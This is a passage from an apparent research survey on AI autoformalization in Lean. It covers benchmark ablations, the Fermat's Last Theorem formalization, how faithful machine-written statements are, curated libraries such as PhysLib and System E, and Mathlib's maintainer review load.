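| All tools, in three separate runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
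| No Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| Can't try out pieces of Lean code | 45 | 36 |
| Can't compile the whole solution | 39 | 24 |
| Can't run Lean in either way | 4 | 1 |
| Can only read, search and edit files | 1 | 1 |

Removing Loogle made almost no difference, but the models had other ways to find what it would have found. They could still search files, and Sol used its file-reading tools about 55 times per run instead of seven. It may also have remembered many of the names it needed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models could do without the library.

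Running Lean was far more important. Either the compiler or the scratchpad was enough for Sol, which solved 39 tasks without the compiler and 45 without the scratchpad. When the compile command was missing, it sometimes used the scratchpad to rebuild it. Without either tool, it could still look up names in Mathlib but couldn't test its code, and nearly every attempt failed. A typical solution has hundreds of lines, and Lean rejects it if even one is wrong.

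The textbook's proof hardly helped. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without it. Neither difference is statistically significant. The team ran both models at lower effort for this comparison than for the main results. The team thinks that current models already know most of this mathematics. If so, knowing the argument isn't the main obstacle on these tasks, though it could be for research that the models haven't seen.

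Turning a known argument into Lean still takes a lot of reasoning. When the team lowered Sol's reasoning effort but kept the same library and tools, its score fell from 201 tasks to 114. The software around the model can also determine whether it finishes. On Bézout's theorem, which counts the points where curves meet, Opus 5 wrote 442 lines in the benchmark's standard setup and stopped before the main step. In Claude Code, it wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof.

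Of the 1,369 failed runs, 1,327 ended because the model gave up and only 42 because it had spent its budget. Astra was more persistent, spending its full budget in 21 of its 60 failures. The same models might therefore succeed in some of the runs they gave up on if they kept going, although the rule against stopping early did not turn any failed run by Opus 5, Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 into a success.

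None of these experiments changed the library. To measure how much coverage still matters, the team would have to add some of the missing lemmas to Mathlib and rerun the same tasks. The results show that Astra can prove most of these theorems even though Mathlib lacks these lemmas, but not how many more it would prove, or how many fewer resources its proofs would take, if Mathlib included them.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

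The largest case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof that Claude agents had written in 11 days. People set priorities but wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal.

Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state in Mathlib because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, but Mathlib lacked most of the advanced number theory in the proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier human-led projects. They added 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, of which about 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate. The total is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

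The announcement doesn't include a count of the Mathlib definitions and lemmas the proof uses, so the number of lines of code measures only what the agents added. The line count also overstates how much was missing from Mathlib, because machine-written proofs can be long-winded and Anthropic estimates that failed early attempts make up about 7% of the final code, excluding boilerplate. A gap this large would once have made the project impossible for a model, but the agents filled it in 11 days with about six billion tokens of output.

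The new code is less general than a library would be. The agents proved several famous theorems, including Ribet's and Mazur's, only in the special cases that the argument needs. Anthropic also notes that the code isn't yet in a form suitable for Mathlib.

Faithfulness was easy to check in this project because only the final statement had to be right, and a program confirmed that it matched Mathlib's own. As in the vanishing theorem project, a bad definition used only in the proof couldn't make the final theorem false. False intermediate statements mainly waste effort, so agents usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them.

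### When the statements are machine-written too

When models formalize a textbook, they write all the theorems and definitions, and each has to match the book. Checking any single statement can't guarantee that the rest are correct. AutoformBench doesn't test whether models can write matching statements, because experts supply them. MathAtlas did test this, but with much weaker models that had no chance to revise.

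In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) checked the statements in three large machine-built projects. The first was their own, OpenMath, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.6 formalized part of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject almost absent from Mathlib. The second was *M2F*, which produced 153,853 lines of Lean from 479 pages of real and convex analysis. In the third, RepoProver formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics in about 130,000 lines, according to *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026).

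A language model compared each Lean statement with its English source and marked the Lean statement as divergent if it didn't imply the English one. In a second check, one model translated the Lean back into English without seeing the source, and another compared the translation with the source.

| Project | Statements checked | Divergent, direct comparison | Divergent, after translating back |
|---|---|---|---|
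| OpenMath | 95 | 42% | 40% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% | 26% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% | 19% |

The two checks often flagged different statements, even though they seem to agree closely. For RepoProver they gave the same verdict 78.4% of the time, but two judges who flagged 18% and 19% of the statements at random would agree about 70% of the time, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The published figures imply that the statements flagged by both checks make up only about 27% of those in OpenMath, 13% in M2F and 8% in RepoProver.

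Two of the researchers also regraded 20 OpenMath statements by hand. They agreed with the direct check on all ten statements it had passed and on eight of the ten it had flagged. If those 20 are typical, about a third of OpenMath's statements are unfaithful, rather than 42%. One of the two wrongly flagged statements defined a matrix whose powers stay bounded. The textbook requires some bound to exist, while the Lean version takes the bound as an input, which is normal in Mathlib.

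The real errors had a few common forms:

- **Missing parts.** The textbook defines three related quantities, and the Lean version defines one.
- **Extra assumptions.** A Lean theorem requires a bound on the size of a matrix that the textbook doesn't mention.
- **Special cases.** A textbook theorem covers n × n matrices for every n, but the agents proved it only for n from 1 to 7.

Lean accepts all of these. The last is the most misleading, because seven correct proofs can look thorough while leaving out infinitely many cases.

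Sometimes, though, an extra assumption corrects an error in the source. Rammal and colleagues had mathematicians review their agents' Lean formalization of a set of combinatorics notes. One theorem in the notes claims that certain numbers of absolute value 1 must be roots of unity, meaning that some positive power of each number is 1. This is false for (3 + 4i)/5, so the agents added the missing condition that the numbers are algebraic integers. An automatic judge that compares the Lean statement only with the printed theorem could count this correction as an error.

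The errors also don't include everything the agents left out. OpenMath has complete proofs for 84 of its textbook's 175 statements and unproved Lean statements for another 12. The direct check passed 55 of the 95 Lean statements it examined, so only about 31% of the textbook's statements had a Lean version that passed.

Meek and colleagues suggest that Mathlib's coverage could explain why OpenMath did so much worse than RepoProver. The order of the three projects fits this explanation, since Mathlib covers OpenMath's subject the least. But the projects also used different agents and different books, and three projects are too few to separate these causes. The M2F figure is especially hard to compare because the English source for 1,834 of its 1,864 statements was a description M2F had generated itself, so the check mostly measures whether M2F's code matches its own descriptions.

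These projects depend heavily on Mathlib even though they add a great deal to it. Only 2% to 5% of their results could be proved with a single Mathlib theorem, so most are new. But Meek and colleagues looked at 30 cases where a textbook proof relied on an earlier result that didn't appear in the Lean proof, and in 24 of them the Lean proof used a Mathlib lemma instead.

The review of the combinatorics notes is another reason to suspect that missing material can lead to unfaithful results. The mathematicians approved most of the code but concluded that the hardest statements weren't faithful. The last two results depended on axioms that the agents had added for facts they hadn't proved. When the library has a gap, agents in a project like this may still produce a file that compiles, with the missing mathematics assumed or left out.

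## What curated libraries can replace in a translator

Strong agents can write much of what a library lacks, but every run costs money and people still have to check what the result means. Experts could instead do more of the work in advance. If a library clearly defined and documented every concept in a field, a small, cheap model might be able to translate into it. Experts could also design a restricted formal language, which would limit what can be expressed but leave less room for mistakes.

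A much stronger prover would not make up for a bad translator. Take the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If AB = AC, the base angles are the ones at B and C:

```lean
open EuclideanGeometry in
theorem base_angles {A B C : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)}
    (h : dist A B = dist A C) : ∠ A B C = ∠ A C B := sorry
```

The middle letter marks the corner of the angle. A translator that mixed up the letters might write `∠ B A C = ∠ C A B`, which means only that the angle at A equals itself. Lean accepts this statement, and even a weak prover can prove it.

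### Four parts of the work

A translator has to recognize the concepts in a sentence, choose a library object for each, write the statement and check what it means. Experts can do some of each part in advance:

| Part | In the triangle example | What a library can provide | What is left for the translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the concept | "Base angles" are those at B and C | Definitions with ordinary names, synonyms and examples | Noticing what the text leaves unsaid |
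| Choosing the object | Ordinary angles, not directed ones | A recommended definition for each purpose | Working out the author's purpose |
| Writing the statement | One assumption and one equation | Notation, types and templates | Putting each thing in the right place |
| Checking the meaning | The equation is about B and C, not A | Types that rule out some mistakes, and tested definitions | Comparing the result with the English |

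Choosing the right object is harder here because Mathlib also has directed angles, which distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise. With those, the same equation is false for a nondegenerate triangle, because the two base angles turn in opposite directions. *Automated Formalization via Conceptual Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* calls this problem "conceptual polymorphism", meaning that the same expression needs different formal definitions in different contexts. A library for school geometry could remove the choice by leaving out directed angles, but it would then be less useful for theorems that need them.

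A library helps less with writing the formal statement. When GPT-4.1 received exactly the right library entries for ProofNet exercises, more than half of its translations probably still failed.

Types can do part of the checking. In a physics library with separate types for lengths and times, Lean rejects a formula that adds one to the other. For a car with constant acceleration a and starting speed v₀, the distance covered is

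x = at²/2 + v₀t

If a translator writes at³ instead of at², the units no longer match and Lean reports an error. But Lean accepts the wrong formula if the translator forgets to divide by 2, because dividing by 2 doesn't change the units.

### A physics library and eight models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lean4Physics*, built a library of this kind and measured how much it helped. Their library, PhysLib, extends Mathlib and a unit system by Terence Tao. The library has the seven basic physical units, rules for calculating with them, and theorems arranged by topic, although it covers only mechanics in detail. They also wrote 200 physics problems in Lean, with one expert formalizing each problem and at least two others checking it.

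Eight models had 16 attempts at each problem, with and without PhysLib in the prompt:

| Model | Without PhysLib | With PhysLib | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 9.0% | 12.5% | 3.5 |
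| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.0% | 13.0% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% | 3.0 |

(The published table has Qwen3-8B's two totals the wrong way round, as its scores by difficulty show.)

The average gain of 11.75 points is misleading, because two models account for more than two thirds of it. The five small models each solved only six to nine more problems out of 200. This is evidence against the idea that a good library can replace a capable model. The models that gained most were those best able to read and use an unfamiliar library.

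The gains also came on the problems that depended less on the library. Li and colleagues divided the competition problems into easy ones, which rely mainly on Mathlib, and hard ones, which need many PhysLib definitions and theorems. With PhysLib in the prompt, Gemini solved 46 of the 62 easy problems, up from 8, but it solved none of the 34 hard ones with or without the library. Li and colleagues noticed that models without the library tried only basic tactics, while models with it used stronger ones for simplifying and calculating. The library may therefore have helped mostly by showing how to turn an equation with units into ordinary arithmetic. The hard problems also need harder mathematics, such as limits, so Gemini may have failed them for reasons other than a lack of skill with PhysLib.

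This experiment tests proving, since every model received a finished Lean statement. The team also added any physical law that a benchmark problem needed and PhysLib lacked, so PhysLib fits these 200 problems better than a real library would.

### A language for Euclidean geometry

Geometry is hard to translate because so much of the argument is in the diagram. In his first proposition, Euclid constructs an equilateral triangle on a segment AB. He draws a circle around A through B and another around B through A, then joins A and B to a point where the circles cross. He never proves that they cross, because anyone looking at the diagram can see it.

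*Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (2024) uses a geometry language inside Lean based on System E, a formal system designed around Euclid's style of reasoning. Automatic provers fill in facts that come from the diagram, so the language model has to translate only what the text states. The language also allows automatic checks of whether two geometry theorems are logically equivalent, which helps score a translation when an expert has already written a reference.

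In *Divide and Abstract*, Min, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding definitions to this kind of language. Their system, DNA, first collects concepts that recur in a set of English statements and writes a reusable formal definition for each. It then splits each statement into smaller clauses, translates them using the new definitions and combines the results. The translator needs no training on the target language.

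Papernotes' *Divide and Abstract*, an online summary that appears to be machine-written, breaks down the results on 140 geometry statements. These are averages for models that don't reason at length before answering:

| Method | Correct at first attempt |
|---|---|
| Direct translation | 18.7% |
| New definitions only | 20.9% |
| Splitting into clauses only | 28.9% |
| Both | 40.6% |
| Splitting, with definitions written by experts | 46.9% |

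A curated library helped the models much more when they had a good method for using it. The machine-written definitions added only about 2 points when the models translated each statement in one go. When the models worked clause by clause, the same definitions added nearly 12 points, about two thirds of the 18 points that the experts' definitions added.

These results are the best support for pairing a good library with a cheaper translator. According to Papernotes, the full system raised GPT-4.1-mini from 4.8% to 42.4%, above the 34.2% that Claude Sonnet 4 scored without it. But Claude reached 58.2% with the same system, so the stronger model kept its lead. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rose from 1.0% to only 9.6%. Building the library also required a strong model, since GPT-5 wrote the formal definitions.

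*MathForm* (2026) takes a similar approach within Mathlib. Its pipeline retrieves definitions and existing formalizations so the model doesn't have to memorize them. The resulting 8-billion-parameter translator gets the best overall results in its category, ahead of larger models. However, the pipeline also produced harder training examples, so the model may have learned some of the library's contents in training.

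A separate language isn't the only way to make geometry manageable. *MechGeo* (2026) works directly in Mathlib and adds a verified library that turns geometric claims into polynomial equations. For example, if the points have coordinates A = (a₁, a₂) and so on, then AB is perpendicular to CD when

(b₁ − a₁)(d₁ − c₁) + (b₂ − a₂)(d₂ − c₂) = 0

A program can then do the algebra. The system's agents break a hard proof into smaller geometric steps and use the polynomial method where it helps. The project formalized and proved 44 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two years earlier, Tsoukalas and colleagues had found that Lean's library couldn't express most Euclidean problems. Work done in Mathlib can also be combined with the rest of the library, which is harder to do with work in a separate language.

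### Templates and narrow languages

Experts can remove the translator if they restrict the questions enough. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for two kinds of problem in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*. One asks whether a given Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, ever stops when it starts on a blank tape. Experts wrote a Lean template and an English template, and a program fills in both from the table of rules that describes the machine. There are 16,777,216 possible machines with three working states, so the supply of problems is large.

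The other kind asks for a proof that two expressions mixing arithmetic and bitwise logic are equal, such as

x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y)

Here ⊕ puts a 1 in each binary position where x and y differ, and ∧ puts a 1 where both have a 1. For x = 3 and y = 1, the right side is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

If the templates are right, the English and Lean versions always match. The method works because the data are already formal and the English only displays them, so it can't translate a sentence that somebody else wrote. The experiments measure provers, so they don't show how much templates improve translation.

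The results show that complete library coverage isn't enough for a proof. The team wrote a library with every identity needed for the two-variable linear problems of the second kind. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98.88% of the individual steps right when given them one at a time, but couldn't assemble them into complete proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a large specialized prover, solved 57.5% of the Turing machine problems and 12% of the others.

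Most useful narrow languages are less restrictive than these templates, and translating into them can still be difficult. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, give two examples from software:

- **Cypher** is a language for querying databases of linked records. On a benchmark with 44,387 pairs of questions and queries, GPT-4o matched the reference query exactly 31% of the time, and 33% after extra training. Exact matching misses queries that are correct but written differently, so the true rates must be higher.
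- **CodeQL** is a language for finding security flaws in programs. Claude Code wrote a working query for 10% of 176 known flaws. A system with documentation search and feedback from language tools reached 53.4%.

A narrow language gives a translator fewer ways to write an answer, but the translator still has to understand the question. Although Cypher's grammar is small, a translator also has to know how each database is organized. Writing a CodeQL query requires knowledge of both program analysis and the flaw the query is meant to find.

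A language designed for one area of mathematics can't express some questions at all. Lee and colleagues ran into this with a series of textbook exercises on the regular 17-sided polygon. The first two are pure algebra, which Mathlib can express easily. The next ones ask for a straightedge-and-compass construction, which the team says would take significant effort to formalize properly. A language designed for the algebra could express the first two exercises but not the rest.

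### The case for building whole theories

*Theory-Level Autoformalization* argues that researchers should stop taking the library as given. It describes geometry in Lean as four layers. The bottom layer contains basic notions such as points and `sameSide`, which means that two points are on the same side of a line. The second defines angles, triangles and other concepts in terms of these. The third contains notation, lemmas and tactics, and only the top layer contains the theorems people want to translate. The best translation method gets 71.4% of the top layer right, but people built the three layers below it.

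The paper's main argument is that real projects already spend most of their effort on the lower layers. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, is a single statement, but its formal proof took 11 years because the team had to build so much supporting theory. New mathematics can also depend on new definitions. Galois's proof that fifth-degree equations have no general solution formula uses groups and would be hard even to express without them. A system that translates one statement at a time into existing terms would never create a concept like groups.

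The paper responds to three opposing views. One, held by some researchers, is that ordinary mathematical reasoning is enough, given how well language models now do without formal proofs. The paper replies that a computer can check a formal proof, so people and AI systems can build on each other's work without reading every detail. This is a good reason to want formal proofs, but it doesn't show that whole theories should be formalized before single theorems.

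Someone still has to give a prover a statement worth proving, as the paper points out in response to those who would put the effort into provers. In hardware verification, specifying what a chip should do is already a bigger obstacle than proving that the chip does it.

The most serious alternative is to keep translating individual statements from a human "blueprint", a detailed plan that breaks a large proof into small lemmas. Math Inc., an AI company, used a blueprint to formalize a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, while an earlier human formalization of the basic theorem took a year and a half. The paper's objections are that Mathlib already had the necessary complex analysis and that blueprints take a lot of expert time to write. The later project also had much more library to start from, which is a reason not to credit the whole speedup to AI.

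The second point is weaker now, because Claude agents wrote all the mathematics in the Fermat project and people only set priorities. The paper also claims that no method attempts to formalize the lower layers automatically. That is no longer true of definitions built on top of Mathlib, since Pan and colleagues had models write the starting definitions for eight theories and the best model succeeded with all of them. Those theories still had their prerequisites in Mathlib, so this was an easier test than building a subject from its most basic notions.

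Whole theories may also need general translators. The paper reports that Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, a model trained to translate into Lean, scored 0.0% on the geometry language, while the general model it was built from scored 20.6%. A translator specialized for one library can apparently become useless with another. The size of the gap is doubtful, though, because Papernotes gives 20.6% as the general model's score with the full DNA system and 4.6% without it.

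### Gaps that remain

Every library will have gaps, but they matter much less in some subjects than in others. When Lee and colleagues tested six systems on graduate algebra exercises, only 60 exercises (3%) were too hard for every system, and 39 of those were in the later, more advanced chapters. They attribute these failures to missing Mathlib definitions. If they are right, missing definitions were a small problem even for a graduate course, at least for producing well-formed statements. The problem is likely to be much worse in research mathematics.

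Curated libraries are more attractive for a well-defined area, such as undergraduate algebra or the specifications for one kind of chip, than for mathematics as a whole. Experts can formalize most of a limited subject, and a translator can use the documentation to recognize when it is about to go beyond what the library covers.

The definitions experts prefer may not suit the translator. Mathlib tends to use very general ones, and for the real numbers some provers did slightly better with Tao's textbook definitions. A library could offer the textbook ε-δ definition of a limit, along with a lemma proving that it is equivalent to the general version. A simple translator could use the textbook definition, and a strong prover could switch to the general one. But the library would then have two definitions to maintain, and the translator would have to choose between them.

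Good documentation can limit how many definitions a translator has to choose from. According to Papernotes, DNA merges overlapping definitions before they reach the translator, leaving about five for every eight it started with. DNA also leaves minor helper definitions out of the documentation because too many entries confuse both models and people.

### Wrong definitions

A shared definition can also spread a mistake. Suppose a geometry library defines a triangle as any three different points but omits the condition that they aren't all on one line. "Every triangle has a circle through its corners" is then false, however carefully a translator writes it. Ten translators using the same library would produce the same false statement, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the problem. If each had written its own definition, at least some would probably have got it right.

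The geometry language allows a less obvious error. According to Papernotes, `formTriangle` takes three points and three lines, and the lines must be in the right order. A translator that mixes them up can produce contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from these, so a prover would then succeed whatever the theorem's conclusion was.

Experts do make mistakes in formal statements. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* counts at least 58 corrections to PutnamBench's 672 Lean problems, or 8.6%, compared with nearly a third for ProofNet. These figures probably overstate the risk for a major library. A benchmark statement can go unused for years, but contributors prove lemmas about a library definition and build other definitions on it, which helps expose errors. For example, if a definition of a triangle allowed all three corners to lie on one line, the mistake would show up as soon as somebody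 tried to prove that a circle passes through them.

Correcting a shared definition corrects every statement that uses it, although some proofs may then stop working. When translators write their own definitions, somebody has to find and fix the same mistake in each one.

A library also helps with checking whether two statements are equivalent. Pure logic can't show that "square" means the same thing as "rectangle and rhombus", so a checker needs the definitions or a lemma connecting them. But giving a checker more facts can also make it treat different statements as equivalent. Even BEq+, which restricts what its tactics can use, may count n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n as equivalent, because it can prove both outright.

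### The people who review the library

Lean can check a new proof, but not whether a definition will be convenient for the rest of the library. Baanen and colleagues say that one concept often has several possible designs, some much easier to use than others. Choosing between them takes experience, and most of Mathlib's maintainers do this work alongside teaching and other jobs.

In August 2025, Mathlib had about 1,500 open pull requests (proposed changes to the library) and around 30 maintainers with the authority to accept them, or about 50 requests per maintainer. Some were not waiting for a maintainer because they needed changes from their authors or depended on other pull requests. Experienced reviewers also helped by approving about a third of the accepted changes before a maintainer looked at them.

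The queue was still slow in 2026. On May 13, according to the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* (2026), a proof that a well-known algorithm for testing whether a number is prime works had been in review for 74 days, a definition of directed hypergraphs for 97 days, and a theorem about infinite products for 112 days. Some other proposals had been in review for less than three weeks. *MathlibPR* calls review the bottleneck for the library's growth and introduces a benchmark to test whether language models can help.

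The library is growing faster than its team of maintainers. In undated slides for a seminar in Bonn, Rothgang counted 230,000 theorems and 26 maintainers. By August 2026 there were 285,000 theorems, an increase of 24%, and 28 maintainers.

Older material also needs maintenance. When volunteers moved Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, they left more than 5,000 notes marking workarounds in the translation, and about 1,500 were still there two years later. Lee and colleagues likewise have to update their exercises when Mathlib is renamed or reorganized in places, and a second mathematician must approve each change. They had completed 430 of the 1,966 exercises when they published, and found checking the meaning more laborious than producing the Lean code.

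AI tools add to the pressure by making proposals easier to write. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* discusses an idea from Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin called "merely true", which would send AI-generated results to a separate library. This would protect the maintainers' time and make more proved results available. But a translator needs well-chosen definitions more than a large number of true theorems, and a separate library without careful review wouldn't supply such definitions.

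### Do strong agents still need a library?

The strongest objection to spending experts' time this way is how quickly models have improved. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of AutoformBench's 341 tasks by writing the missing material itself. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues note that general models trained heavily on programming now outperform smaller models specialized for Lean. A cheap translator with an excellent library may therefore have to compete with a strong agent that needs much less help.

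The earlier formula for a translator's success rate, cs + (1 − c)u, shows how this changes the value of coverage. If experts raise the library's coverage c by an amount Δ, and the success rates s (on covered theorems) and u (on the rest) stay the same, the overall rate rises by

Δ(s − u)

Suppose a translator succeeds 90% of the time when the library has the definitions it needs, and experts raise coverage from 50% to 60%. If the translator always fails when a definition is missing, its overall success rate rises by 9 percentage points. If an agent can write the missing definitions and succeeds in 70% of those cases, the overall rate rises by only 2 points.

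The formula leaves out the cost of checking. If 50 papers use a concept that isn't in the library, agents may write 50 slightly different definitions, and a person who wants to trust the results has to read them all. With a shared definition, experts can check it once. If checking one private definition costs d, and reviewing and maintaining a shared one costs R, the shared definition is cheaper for m statements when

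md > R

If R is ten times d, the shared definition gives a net benefit from the eleventh statement onward. Sharing is therefore easy to justify for common concepts but hard to justify for specialized ones that nobody will use again. Many formal results seem to be specialized in this way, since most entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs are not used by any other entry.
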